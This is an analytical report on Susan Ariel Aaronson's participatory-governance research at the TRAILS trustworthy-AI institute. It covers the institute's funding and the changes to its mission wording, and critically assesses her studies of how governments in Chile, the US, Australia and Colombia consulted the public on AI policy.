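# Susan Ariel Aaronson's work at TRAILS, the NSF-NIST institute for trustworthy AI

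## The TRAILS institute and Aaronson's position in it

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University (GW) who studies how governments make rules for data and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 she has helped lead the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), a research consortium of the University of Maryland, GW, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Her part of the institute studies governments and what officials could do to deserve the public's trust when they make AI policy, while other parts work on the technology and the people who use it.

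### Founding and funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, announced TRAILS on 4 May 2023 as one of seven new AI institutes, which together were to receive $140 million. NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, share the cost of TRAILS's $20 million award. NSF presented TRAILS as the first institute of its kind to combine participatory design, technology and governance. In BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness*, Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer scientist who directs TRAILS, said that NSF had turned down an earlier Maryland proposal and that he was unsure about trying again until David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW, suggested a joint application with Morgan State.

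The award, number 2229885, is a cooperative agreement, a form of federal funding in which the agency is more involved than in an ordinary grant. It runs from 1 June 2023 to an estimated end on 31 May 2028, and the money arrives in instalments. UMD College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* gives an older figure of $7,626,273 awarded to date. By 10 September 2025 the total had reached $17,190,049, according to HigherGov's federal awards database entry, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, which listed the project as ongoing with the same end date. That left about $2.8 million of the $20 million award still to come. Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland in August 2026, still gave the award as $20 million, so there is no sign of a cut or an early end. TRAILS has divided the budget so that no one university receives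 most of it.

### What "trustworthy" means here

Trustworthy AI is AI that merits reliance because it is, for example, safe, fair, transparent and accountable. The field has no agreed definition. In UMD Right Now's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Daumé started from the idea that people "overtrust" systems with tasks the systems cannot do and "undertrust" systems that would help them. On that view, the goal is to match people's trust to what a system deserves. The institute's listed aims are looser and include research that will increase trust in AI over time. These goals can conflict, because a project that made people more comfortable with a bad system would increase trust that the system didn't deserve.

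*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), by Broniatowski, Alexa Alice Joubin, Aaronson and others at GW, traces the disagreement behind the missing definition to four worldviews. Technocrats treat trust as a matter of measurement. A relational view places it in the dealings between people and systems, as a kind of social contract. Critical scholars consider trust in relation to power, and pragmatists care about everyday checking. The paper argues that a rigorous framework must include all four, even where they contradict each other. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), the paper grew out of conversations in GW's own Trustworthy AI initiative, which is separate from TRAILS.

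### Four lines of research

TRAILS's *Research* page lists a leader for each of the institute's lines of research, which it calls "thrusts". Katie Shilton, a professor of information at Maryland, leads participatory design, which tries to build AI around the values and interests of a wider range of people than its developers. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, leads methods and metrics, which covers algorithms and measures that let people understand how a system behaves and what it is good for. Broniatowski leads sense-making, which studies how people interpret AI systems and when a system's reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability produce an appropriate level of trust. Aaronson leads participatory governance, which means making public policy with the people it affects, so that officials seek, consider and respond to their views.

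Maryland contributes expertise in machine learning and in how technical systems and social life shape each other, and GW contributes expertise in law, policy, governance and systems engineering. Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, develops teaching materials and works with communities. Its faculty and students, led by Virginia Byrne, take part in all four thrusts. Cornell adds expertise in the behavioural sciences, including psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and attitudes.

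NIST both funds TRAILS and works with it. Its officials agreed to collaborate on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for qualities such as safety, privacy, explainability and accuracy. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director in 2023, explained at the launch that the ability to measure AI systems' trustworthiness and their effects on people and society was limited. According to TRAILS's *Partnerships* page, TRAILS and NIST later co-hosted the first plenary meeting of the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium.

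### Changes in the wording of the mission

TRAILS has rewritten its description of whom it serves. The older descriptions appear in *On a Mission*, a list of aims that TRAILS posted on the research repository Zenodo, and in an earlier version of its *Research* page. They differ as follows from the current research page and the current home page, which states TRAILS's mission and aims.

| Text | Earlier wording | Later wording |
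|---|---|---|
| Mission | feedback from communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized" | feedback from "communities" |
| Aims | "Centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" | "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI" |
| Participatory design | "diverse groups of people", above all those marginalised before | "a broader range of stakeholders", with opportunities for "all Americans" |
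| Participatory governance | "broader participation, accountability, and inclusiveness" | "broader participation and accountability" |

Most of these pages are undated, but their order is fairly clear. The earlier research page lists Shilton and Goldstein as associate professors and has three primary institutions, while the later one lists them as full professors and adds Cornell as a fourth. GW's news site still used the long form of the mission in February 2024 and had the short form by March 2026. In July 2025, Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* gave another version, in which the institute encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and "human flourishing".

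No reason for the changes appears in these texts. In September 2025 the federal award description still used the older language, including the phrase "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". In Aaronson's own thrust, the edit removed one word, "inclusiveness", and kept both of her research questions.

### Aaronson's role and earlier work

As lead principal investigator of TRAILS, Daumé directs the project and answers to the funding agency for it. Broniatowski and Aaronson share that responsibility as its co-principal investigators at GW, and Broniatowski also runs the GW site. In her curriculum vitae, Aaronson (2025) lists her share of the award as $200,000, apparently a yearly figure.

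Her research thrust is about how policymakers, at every level of government in the United States and abroad, can foster trust in AI systems and give the people who design and deploy those systems a reason to widen participation and accept accountability. In the original award description, the task was instead to document and analyse how governments regulate both data and technologies. The description also included a plan for ethnographers, researchers who observe a group at close quarters, to study TRAILS itself and record how technical choices affect governance.

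The thrust includes data governance because AI systems learn from data. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine how anyone may collect, share and use data, whether public, personal or proprietary (owned by a firm, for instance). Aaronson's papers on the data behind AI models fall under this part of the thrust, and her studies of public consultations fall under participation.

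She came to both subjects from the history of trade. She earned a doctorate in economic and business history from Johns Hopkins University in 1993. *Trade and the American Dream* (1996) is a social history of US trade policy after the Second World War, and *Taking Trade to the Streets* (2001) covers the public's efforts to shape globalisation. With Jamie Zimmerman she wrote *Trade Imbalance* (2007), on the struggle to give human rights weight in trade policymaking. Her interest in who gets a hearing when officials settle technical matters therefore long predates her work on AI. During the 2010s she turned to the internet, "digital protectionism" and cross-border data flows in her articles.

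That work led to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at GW, which she conceived and still directs. The Hub teaches policymakers, journalists and the public about data governance through webinars, study groups and papers. It also maps how countries govern public, proprietary and personal data, and *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, her profile at GW's Elliott School of International Affairs, describes it as the only organisation in the world to do so. *Susan Aaronson*, a profile from the Washington think tank ITIF, dates the Hub's activity from 2019, but her CV has her directing it since 2008. Its money has come largely from elsewhere. She lists $700,000 over three years from the Koch Foundation and a GW business centre, and another $175,000 for the mapping from the Ford Foundation, Minderoo and a third funder.

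The Hub and TRAILS overlap in practice, which makes it easy to credit TRAILS with work it did not fund. They held a joint conference on gaps in data governance for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A paper's listing on TRAILS's *Susan Ariel Aaronson, Co-PI* page is not evidence of TRAILS funding, since the page includes several papers from 2022 and one from March 2023, all older than the award. One of these is *Missing Persons*, a study of national AI strategies that Aaronson wrote with Adam Zable. It was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where she is a senior fellow and which has published most of her papers on AI policy.

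### Seed grants, conferences and teaching

More than 100 researchers now take part in TRAILS, and the institute gives teams of them small "seed" grants, hoping they will later win larger sums from other funders. It has awarded about $3.45 million to 25 projects over four rounds. The first round, on 24 January 2024, was by far the largest, with just over $1.5 million for eight projects. These projects, described in GW Today's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), include a chatbot to help smokers quit and robots to support the families of autistic children.

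That September five more teams received $685,000. One of them was to work with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory on safer self-driving vehicles, according to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*. The third round, dated 22 July 2025, gave just over $750,000 to seven projects, according to UMIACS (2025), the Maryland computing institute that helps administer TRAILS. In one project, Zoe Szajnfarber of GW is studying how more mature fields divide responsibility for safety, to see what AI governance could borrow.

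The fourth round, in August 2026, gave just over $515,000 to five projects. Aaronson is not part of the project closest to her thrust, in which Joseph Dunne of GW, with Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland, will examine how local governments in Maryland and Washington put broad AI principles into daily practice and how officials involve the public in those decisions. Broniatowski has pointed to an earlier grant, for a project on AI tools for teachers, that led to more funding as intended, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to improve mathematics teaching after a series of other awards.

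TRAILS also runs an annual conference at GW. TRAILS counted more than 400 attendees at the first, in February 2025, from universities, companies, think tanks, federal agencies and nonprofits. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) reports that at the second, in March 2026, Daumé offered a five-year-old's definition of "trusted" ("is there to help me") and conceded that academics would quibble with it.

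TRAILS teaches people ranging from schoolchildren to congressional staff, for whom it has set up a study group on AI. UMD Economics' *Interdisciplinary AI Summer Undergrad Research Opportunity* (2026) advertised the institute's ten-week summer 2026 research program at Maryland, which was open to undergraduates from any field and offered an $8,000 stipend. In March 2026, eleven awards of up to $25,000 funded activities including summer camps, workshops for teachers and families, and training for public librarians.

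### The website for policymakers

Aaronson received one grant across the four rounds, in the first. She and Broniatowski planned a prototype website that would let policymakers search academic research on trustworthy and participatory AI. They would select publications by TRAILS researchers that had implications for policy, summarise each one, and file it by research question, issue, keyword and how policymakers might use it. They would then test over time whether policymakers found the database useful. The Elliott School's *Elliott Faculty Awarded TRAILS AI Institute Seed Funding* (6 February 2024) described the same plan. Neither announcement gave the size of the grant, though the average in that round was roughly $190,000.

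The test was the most valuable part of the proposal. A university can easily put its papers online, but it is harder to learn whether a legislator's aide with an afternoon to spare would find and use them. That question bears directly on what Aaronson's thrust is supposed to discover.

There is no public sign of a finished site. The items about Aaronson on TRAILS's *News* page cover the first round of grants but no launch. TRAILS's *Trustworthy AI Resources* page directs readers to a library of the institute's papers in Zotero, a reference manager, and to a selection of books, courses and reports, but none of these are arranged by policy use. Aaronson's GW profile does not mention the project, and her CV's list of grants has no separate entry for it.

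*TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*, published by UMD Computer Science in March 2026, mentions a "TRAILS database" as a source of participatory AI projects for Shilton and María Isabel Magaña to evaluate. The announcement does not connect this database with the website, which was meant to hold publications. Aaronson and Broniatowski had promised only a prototype, so they may have built one and kept it private, but they do not appear to have published findings on whether policymakers would use such a website.

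## How Aaronson judges whether a government listened

Aaronson judges a government by how its officials handle a public consultation, above all by whether they later show that the answers changed anything. She developed this test with Adam Zable, a policy researcher at the Hub, and they applied it to national AI strategies, which set out what governments want from AI and where public research money should go.

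### The argument for asking

In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) start from the observation that users often cannot tell how an AI system reached a prediction or recommendation that affects them. Some do not realise they are dealing with AI at all, and even the designers may be unable to explain a result. Yet these systems run partly on data about their users. If users see that data misused, they may learn to distrust both the systems and the officials who regulate them.

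Governments want AI for national security and economic growth, so they have their own reasons to prevent this. Aaronson and Zable argue that officials who inform, consult and involve citizens are "likely to build trust in their efforts". They want a feedback loop in which officials ask, citizens answer, and officials show what they changed as a result. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) compares the loop to science as the philosopher Karl Popper described it. A scientist proposes a hypothesis and other scholars judge whether it holds. In a democracy, representatives should be just as open about their positions so that their fellow citizens can review those positions.

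Aaronson and Zable put trust first among the reasons for consulting the public, but they also list benefits that have little to do with it. The public may notice things that specialists miss. People who have been through a consultation may understand the resulting rules better and so comply with them. Repeated consultation also lets policy change as society's needs change.

### Does participation lead to trust?

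Aaronson's studies measure how governments consult but not people's trust before or after, so evidence that consultation builds trust has to come from other research. *Missing Persons* relies partly on a World Bank literature review, Kumagai and Iorio's *Building Trust in Government through Citizen Engagement*, which separates two kinds of trust. "Outcome-based" trust depends on how well a government performs against people's expectations. "Process-based" trust depends on how officials involved people in a decision, and it can last even when those people dislike the result. Aaronson's argument depends on process-based trust. Kumagai and Iorio think that trust and engagement reinforce each other, but they report little consensus among scholars about why trust has declined or how governments could restore it.

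In surveys, people who feel they have a say in politics are much more likely to trust their government. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people in 33 member countries whether the political system gave people like them a say. Among those who felt it did, 69% trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who felt it did not, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). The gap ranged from 36 percentage points in Chile to 60 in Australia. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already trust a government may be more willing to believe that it listens. Party loyalty also confounds the comparison, because supporters of a governing party are more likely both to trust the government and to feel they have a say.

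Another chapter of the same survey, the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), fits one part of Aaronson's argument. People who complained of too few chances to talk to officials were only 3 points less likely than others to trust the government. For people who thought elected officials did not care what they wanted, the difference was 16 points. Only 32% of respondents thought a government likely to adopt the views it heard in a consultation. If these figures are any guide, opening another comment page will do little for trust unless people believe someone will act on what they write. The OECD warns that token exercises can reduce trust.

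Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults to read about an invented decision on a universal basic income of €200 a week. The decision always went against the reader's stated view. In some versions, a citizens' assembly (a randomly chosen group that hears from experts and deliberates) had first given non-binding advice. When the decision followed that advice, readers rated the process almost a full point fairer, on a scale from 0 to 10, than when there was no assembly. When the decision went against the advice, the gain was about half a point, and readers were no more willing to accept the result than if there had been no assembly. Most of the benefit came from people with little trust in politicians, the group governments presumably most want to reach. Still, the study measured fairness and acceptance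 rather than trust, and a citizens' assembly demands far more than a call for comment, which is a government's open invitation to send in views.

Results from a real assembly in Lisbon are less encouraging. Its organisers picked participants at random, which allowed a natural experiment. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* reports that two full-day sessions increased participants' political knowledge and their sense that government responds to people like them. The researchers found no evidence that trust in institutions also rose.

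There is less evidence specific to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)*, a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust. Their earlier attitudes, such as concern about privacy, predicted trust better. This is evidence against expecting much from information alone. A more intensive exercise had more effect. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, a study with a control group, citizens learned about and discussed the use of AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work schemes and parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions. However, a person can support a use of AI without trusting the officials who govern it.

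The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim than Aaronson's, that people think a decision is fairer when officials act on citizens' advice. It is uncertain whether this leads to trust in institutions, and in *Rebuilding Trust?* Kim, Dale and Tsoir call the findings to date mixed. Aaronson also shifts between trust in AI, trust in the rules for AI and trust in government, and a consultation could improve one without affecting the others. She still makes the claim in *Lost in Translation* (2025), a later study of consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States.

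### Why most citizens stay silent

A feedback loop also needs people who will respond, and most people do not. Aaronson accepts the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that one person's vote or comment has almost no chance of changing a policy, while learning enough to comment well takes time. Most people therefore remain, in Olson's phrase, "rationally ignorant" about public affairs and focus on a few matters close to home. AI is unlikely to be one of those matters because it is complicated and hard to see.

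The same people may join a group when something does affect them. Aaronson and Zable's examples are a coffee-shop worker with irregular hours who joins a union and the parent of a sick child who joins a cancer society. They then become part of the organised public, represented by unions, firms, professional associations and campaign groups, which hire lobbyists, testify to legislatures and sit on advisory committees. The unorganised public speaks to government only when asked. If only organised interests respond to a consultation, officials therefore hear mostly what they would have heard anyway.

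Aaronson and Zable call the result a "catch-22". Officials in a democracy need the consent of citizens who have little motive to take part, and who have even less if they distrust the officials. The OECD's figures partly support Olson. Only 8% of people had taken part in a public consultation in the previous year, and about three in ten of the rest said they had chosen not to. Those who chose not to were less likely than others to complain of lacking information about government, so ignorance does not seem to have kept them away. Other people might respond to better outreach, since 29% of all respondents said they did not know enough about how to engage.

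### Five questions and 14 indicators

Aaronson and Zable turned these concerns into five questions about each consultation, with 14 yes-or-no indicators beneath them.

| Question | Indicators |
|---|---|
| How and when did the government engage citizens? | A formal consultation open to the unorganised public; a closed group of experts with at least one civil society member; other settings such as workshops; public input at the initial stage; engagement before the final text; several stages of engagement |
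| What materials did it give them? | Background documents for the formal consultation; adequate information for people taking part in other ways |
| Did it seek a broad cross-section? | Both online and offline options; efforts to include people with disabilities or historically marginalised groups |
| Who took part? | Comments or commenters that outsiders can identify; a published summary that covers the make-up of respondents |
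| Did it show that it used the feedback? | An acknowledgement of the comments; an explanation of how they entered the strategy |

Most of the answers came from documents governments had put online, though the authors also wrote to the agencies responsible. In her later papers, Aaronson calls her method a "landscape analysis". She lists who responded to a consultation, groups them by type and traces what the government did with their comments.

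The last question is the most important for her argument and also the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on the government's own account. A government that rewrote its strategy after reading the comments would fail if it didn't say so, and it would pass by crediting the public with a change it had already planned.

### The IAP2 spectrum

To compare how much governments involved the public, Aaronson and Zable used a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a practitioners' body. The scale has five levels, each with a promise to the public (IAP2, 2018). Aaronson and Zable turned the levels into questions about AI strategies.

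| Level | Promise to the public | What Aaronson and Zable asked |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | Did people get helpful information before the strategy came out? |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how public input influenced the decision | Did officials ask both the organised and unorganised public? Did they acknowledge the comments? Did they explain their effect? |
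| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and to report back | Did officials work directly with the public throughout? |
| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and follow it as far as possible | Did the public help set the initial direction, and did officials show that they had incorporated its concerns? |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Did the public have the final say? |

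Aaronson and Zable split the "consult" level into three steps (consult, acknowledge and respond), which let them give a government credit for asking even if it never answered. IAP2's own wording is stricter because it includes reporting back in the promise to consult, so a government that collects comments but doesn't report back has broken that promise.

IAP2 says on its Australasian website that different levels of participation can be legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and degree of concern involved. Aaronson and Zable use the levels more like a score, where higher is better. That seems fair at the lower end, since a national strategy is rarely so urgent that officials have no time to explain it and answer comments. It is less obvious that a government should let the public make the final decision on one.

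### What "Missing Persons" found

The sample came from the Hub's map of data governance and covered 68 countries and the European Union. By October 2022, 43 of them had an AI strategy. Only 18 had tried to engage their citizens in it, and 13 of those had issued an open invitation to comment. Aaronson and Zable credited the governments of Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay with showing how comments had changed the text.

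On the adapted scale, seven of the 18 countries did not reach even "inform". India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after finishing their strategies, and Norway asked for comments without giving people any information. For Malaysia and Türkiye, the authors could not verify that people had received information beforehand, which is a weaker reason for a low rating. Only Chile reached "involve", and none reached "collaborate".

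Few governments made it easy to take part. Most relied on websites or emailed surveys and allowed about a month for comments, although Brazil gave three months and some countries as little as two weeks. Where Aaronson and Zable could sort the respondents, few were ordinary members of the public. In Norway, unaffiliated individuals submitted less than 4% of the 51 responses, or about two. Aaronson and Zable could not tell whether so few people took part because the public lacked interest, as Olson would predict, or because officials failed to publicise the consultations.

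### Chile through the five questions

Chile engaged people early and more than once. The government convened experts, released a tentative outline of its strategy for comment, held webinars and regional round tables, and opened a formal consultation before it published the final text. Respondents had a complete draft strategy to read.

To reach a broad cross-section of people, the organisers arranged round tables for regions around the country and encouraged people to convene their own workshops. The pandemic forced all but the first two round tables online, which shut out people without internet access. The government's report on who took part breaks down 209 participants by age, gender, education and region, and about 86% were individuals rather than organisations. Aaronson and Zable were unsure whether 209 was a count of people or of comments, and they contradict themselves on whether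 the report gave participants' professions. Without that information, nobody can tell how many of the individuals were AI specialists.

Chile did best on using feedback. After the consultation, officials published a report on what they had done with the suggestions. They had reworded some objectives and added others, including promoting regulation of personal data and fostering communities of people who use public interest data.

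Aaronson and Zable also cite a less favorable judgment of Chile. Researchers at the digital rights group Derechos Digitales reviewed the consultations in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay and found them inadequate, partly because they did not include women, remote communities and people without internet access. Both judgments of Chile can be right, because a government can answer the people who write to it without having reached everyone else.

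### Turnout and responsiveness

France received 2,407 contributions, more than any other country for which the study has a figure. Its website let people comment on proposed courses of action, suggest new ones and argue with each other. In its strategy, the government referred to these contributions but did not explain how it had responded to them, so France is not among the four.

The number of comments is a poor guide to whether a government listened. The United States received 46 responses when officials asked in 2018 how to revise the 2016 strategy. In the 2019 version, they explained that this feedback had led them to add a strategy on expanding public-private engagement. Uruguay received only 28 comments, and an official replied to each one.

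The American case also shows that being among the four reveals little about who got an answer. Businesses, business associations and professional associations sent about two-thirds of the responses, and many of them would presumably have welcomed the addition. Unaffiliated individuals sent 9%, or about four responses.

Germany's place among the four is harder to defend, and a stricter count would leave three governments. Germany invited only organisations to comment, so it is not on the paper's own list of 13 open consultations, although the summary counts all four countries among the 13. German officials never stated how they had used the comments. Aaronson and Zable inferred an influence from how much space the strategy gave to summarising them. France's strategy also summarised or referred to comments, but they did not accept that as evidence.

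### Limits of the study

Aaronson and Zable acknowledge that their sample does not represent the world's countries, so 18 out of 43 is not a global rate. Because they relied on public documents, a poorly kept website can look like a poor consultation. Uruguay took its consultation page down during the research, and three other governments' strategies mentioned workshops or similar events that they could not find recorded anywhere else. Aaronson and Zable also counted only strategies set out in a single document, which excluded Colombia.

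The gaps are worst on who took part. Australia, India, Italy, Jordan, Peru and Poland published nothing about their participants, and France and Indonesia gave names without enough detail to classify them. This weakens the paper's claim that the general public "barely participated", which holds for the countries with usable records but can't be checked for many of the others.

The paper's author note lists Aaronson's role at TRAILS, but she and Zable began building the underlying data set at the Hub in 2021. Their count of strategies stops in October 2022, before the institute existed.

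## What happened when three governments asked the public about AI

In 2025 Aaronson published two studies of how officials handled calls for public comment on AI. *Talking to a Brick Wall*, from April, covers one American consultation. In *Lost in Translation*, from October, she and Michael Moreno compare that consultation with ones in Australia and Colombia. She concluded in both studies that officials had not really listened. She has good evidence that few people took part and that officials did little to find more. Her evidence on whether officials used the comments they received is weaker, especially for the United States and Australia.

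### The American call for comment

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information and telecommunications policy, to consult the public on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces from a given input. Meta published the weights of some of its models, while OpenAI kept those of its leading models private. People who have the weights can run a model on their own machines, adapt it and keep their data private. However, they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model or take it back. NTIA's report on the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cites research that found removing the safeguards from one of Meta's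 models cost less than $200.

NTIA asked nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions. Most respondents answered only one or two, and Aaronson thought some of them were confused. She contradicts herself about the background material, judging it not clear enough for the broader public in her findings but crediting NTIA in her conclusion with giving participants the information they needed.

Aaronson counts the comment period from 20 February to 27 March 2024, just over five weeks. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 26 February, which left 30 days to comment.

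Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, announced the call at one Washington policy group in December 2023 and promoted it at another six days before the deadline. Aaronson found no other outreach. Because NTIA did not have to publish a record of every contact, she concedes that she cannot say whether it made a significant effort. In her executive summary, however, she states without this caveat that NTIA did not make an extensive effort to get diverse responses. NTIA's own report describes its outreach as extensive and mentions two public events with policy and technology experts, which may be the two she found.

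### Who answered

Aaronson counted 326 comments after removing duplicates. Individuals sent 241 of them (74%), firms 30, think tanks and research groups 25, nonprofits 17, and trade associations nine. In *Missing Persons*, by contrast, individuals were scarce.

She nevertheless argues that most commenters were people with a direct stake, such as engineers, artists and teachers, and that very few consumers took part. This is hard to establish because 81 of the individuals, about a third, were anonymous, and some of them gave only a profession or initials. It is also unclear why a teacher who uses AI should count as an insider rather than a member of the public.

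A 2023 YouGov poll that she cites is a better reason to doubt that the comments represented the public. Most commenters supported open models, though many also described risks. In the poll, which set out arguments on both sides, 23% of 1,128 people supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% were opposed and 30% did not know. The poll and the call for comments used different questions, but the gap is large enough that officials who treated the comments as a vote would probably have misjudged public opinion.

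Aaronson also tried to ask NTIA why its report did not summarise the comments. In August 2024 she wrote to a contact named in the notice. He put her off because he was about to go on holiday, then did not answer her later emails. When she wrote to Davidson in September, he replied at once and arranged a discussion with his staff for 4 October. Two days before the discussion, she asked to interview the staff about the consultation, and NTIA cancelled it. The paper's title comes from her comparison of the experience to talking to a brick wall.

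### Did NTIA ignore the comments?

Aaronson's main criticism is that NTIA "barely referred" to the comments in its July 2024 report. The report contradicts this. NTIA writes that it received 332 comments and based its findings "in large part" on them and on its outreach. In the first 125 endnotes alone, it names about 39 commenters and quotes many of them at length.

Some of these notes show officials weighing disagreements. NTIA gave two estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, one of about a year and a half and another of six months to a year, then added Meta's view that no general estimate was possible. Comments also appear in the main text, including an argument that the First Amendment protects sharing model weights.

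Some evidence suggests that comments shaped the analysis too. NTIA assessed "marginal" risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and older technologies already pose, and one endnote cites 17 commenters in support of this approach. In a speech while the call was still open, Davidson said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. Aaronson quotes that speech and treats it as the only sign that NTIA considered the feedback. This evidence doesn't prove that the comments changed anyone's mind, since NTIA may have favoured the approach already. But NTIA would meet the standard that *Missing Persons* applied to Germany, under which summarising the comments was enough.

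A narrower version of her complaint holds up. NTIA gave no breakdown of who had commented and did not say which recommendations drew on the comments. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, but of the roughly 39 commenters NTIA names in those endnotes, all but three are organisations, and the three exceptions appear to be specialists. One of the organisations quoted, the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the report on the day it came out, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). An artist or teacher who commented would have had much more trouble finding a reply. NTIA seems to have listened mainly to organisations, which fits Aaronson's wider argument better than the claim that it listened to nobody.

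### Australia and Colombia

The comparative study is clearly TRAILS work, since Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge support from the institute's award. They describe it as the third of four papers on the feedback loop. The Hub's publications page lists a later paper by the two of them, due in February 2026, but it does not look like the fourth because it examines whether chatbot developers act responsibly towards users.

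*Lost in Translation* covers these three countries partly because each had published the comments it received. Canada, for example, does not publish comments, for privacy reasons. Governments that do are probably more open than most, so the sample may make governments in general look better than they are. The table's figures come from the paper, except for the population shares, which assume about 27 million people in Australia, 53 million in Colombia and 340 million in the United States.

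| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Models with downloadable weights |
| Comment period | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Share of population | 0.0019% (19 per million) | 0.00014% (1.4 per million) | 0.0001% (1 per million) |
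| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
| Result | Interim response, January 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Report, July 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno put the response in each country at less than 1% of the population, but it was far smaller than that. Even Australia's share was only about 0.002%. A low share does not by itself discredit a consultation, because a well-chosen sample of a thousand people would represent any of these populations better than a much larger group of volunteers.

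Australia made the most effort. Besides taking written submissions for two months, officials held 11 roundtables, three of them with ministers, and an online town hall. The town hall drew 345 people and the roundtables 204, but the government did not publish who attended. Even if nobody both attended an event and sent a submission, the total was about 1,060 participants, or 0.004% of the population.

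During Australia's consultation, a royal commission reported on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automation to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. *Lost in Translation* suggests that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment on AI, which would fit Olson's account of when people speak up.

Colombia's consultation lasted nine days. The science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comment, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the call on social media on 1 February, five days before the consultation closed. More than half of the 73 participants were academics, and nearly 80% claimed expertise in education, research and innovation.

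The figures for individuals cannot be compared across the countries. Colombian officials gave people a form that asked about their sector, so Aaronson and Moreno classified nearly all of the 73 respondents by where they worked and only one as an "individual". An American professor writing in a personal capacity would have counted as an individual.

The Australian figures also contain errors. Aaronson and Moreno's table lists 47 anonymous individuals, but the figure in their text is 81, which is the American number. Trade associations made 14.3% of submissions according to the text, but 6.7% according to the table. The table is probably right, since its counts add up to the 447 submissions the government published.

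### Why none of the three counted as responsive

*Lost in Translation* places all three governments on the same step of the adapted IAP2 scale. Each informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but Aaronson and Moreno say that none was responsive because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies".

Their own account of Australia conflicts with this. They describe an interim response in which the government set out what it had heard and matched concerns to measures. After submissions urged specialised oversight, the government created a temporary expert group to help design safeguards for AI and committed to exploring a permanent body. It also took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual.

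Australia appears to have done at least as much as the United States did to earn credit in *Missing Persons*. Aaronson and Moreno could reply that Australia's advisory group, which lasted only until 30 September 2024, was a way to collect more advice and did not change what companies may do. But that test is stricter than the earlier one, and they don't explain the change.

Aaronson and Moreno's case is stronger for Colombia. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with a statement that citizens' opinions and suggestions had improved it. When Moreno asked how, the ministry replied in May 2025 that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions into the final document, but it did not name any change. Aaronson and Moreno report that the final text kept the draft's structure and content, with no revisions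 marked.

Six days was little time to revise a national roadmap, although the ministry had only 73 forms to read. The study does not include a line-by-line comparison of the draft and final text, which would settle whether anything changed. Even if the ministry used the comments, the people who sent them had no way to tell, so the feedback loop failed.

### What Aaronson would change

Aaronson and Moreno announce eight recommendations and list seven. The missing one, that governments do more to give citizens an opportunity to comment, mostly repeats the others. They want officials to:

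- teach people about AI and give them plain background material, such as short videos
- keep comment portals open permanently, with a named contact who is always available
- advertise each call widely, with help from people the public trusts
- hold regular online town halls on AI
- try policy hackathons, public challenges and crowdsourcing
- design consultations for people without reliable internet access and for marginalised groups
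- respond to what people say

Most of these would bring in more comments or better-informed ones. That would help in Colombia, where many potential commenters presumably never heard of the consultation. It would do less about officials who collect comments without explaining what they did with them, which Aaronson considers the more serious failure. Australia held a town hall, but she still did not count it as responsive. Greater numbers don't guarantee a representative group either. Aaronson mentions a 2020 Statistics Canada online survey that drew 37,000 people in two weeks, but the agency warned that they did not represent Canadians' views.

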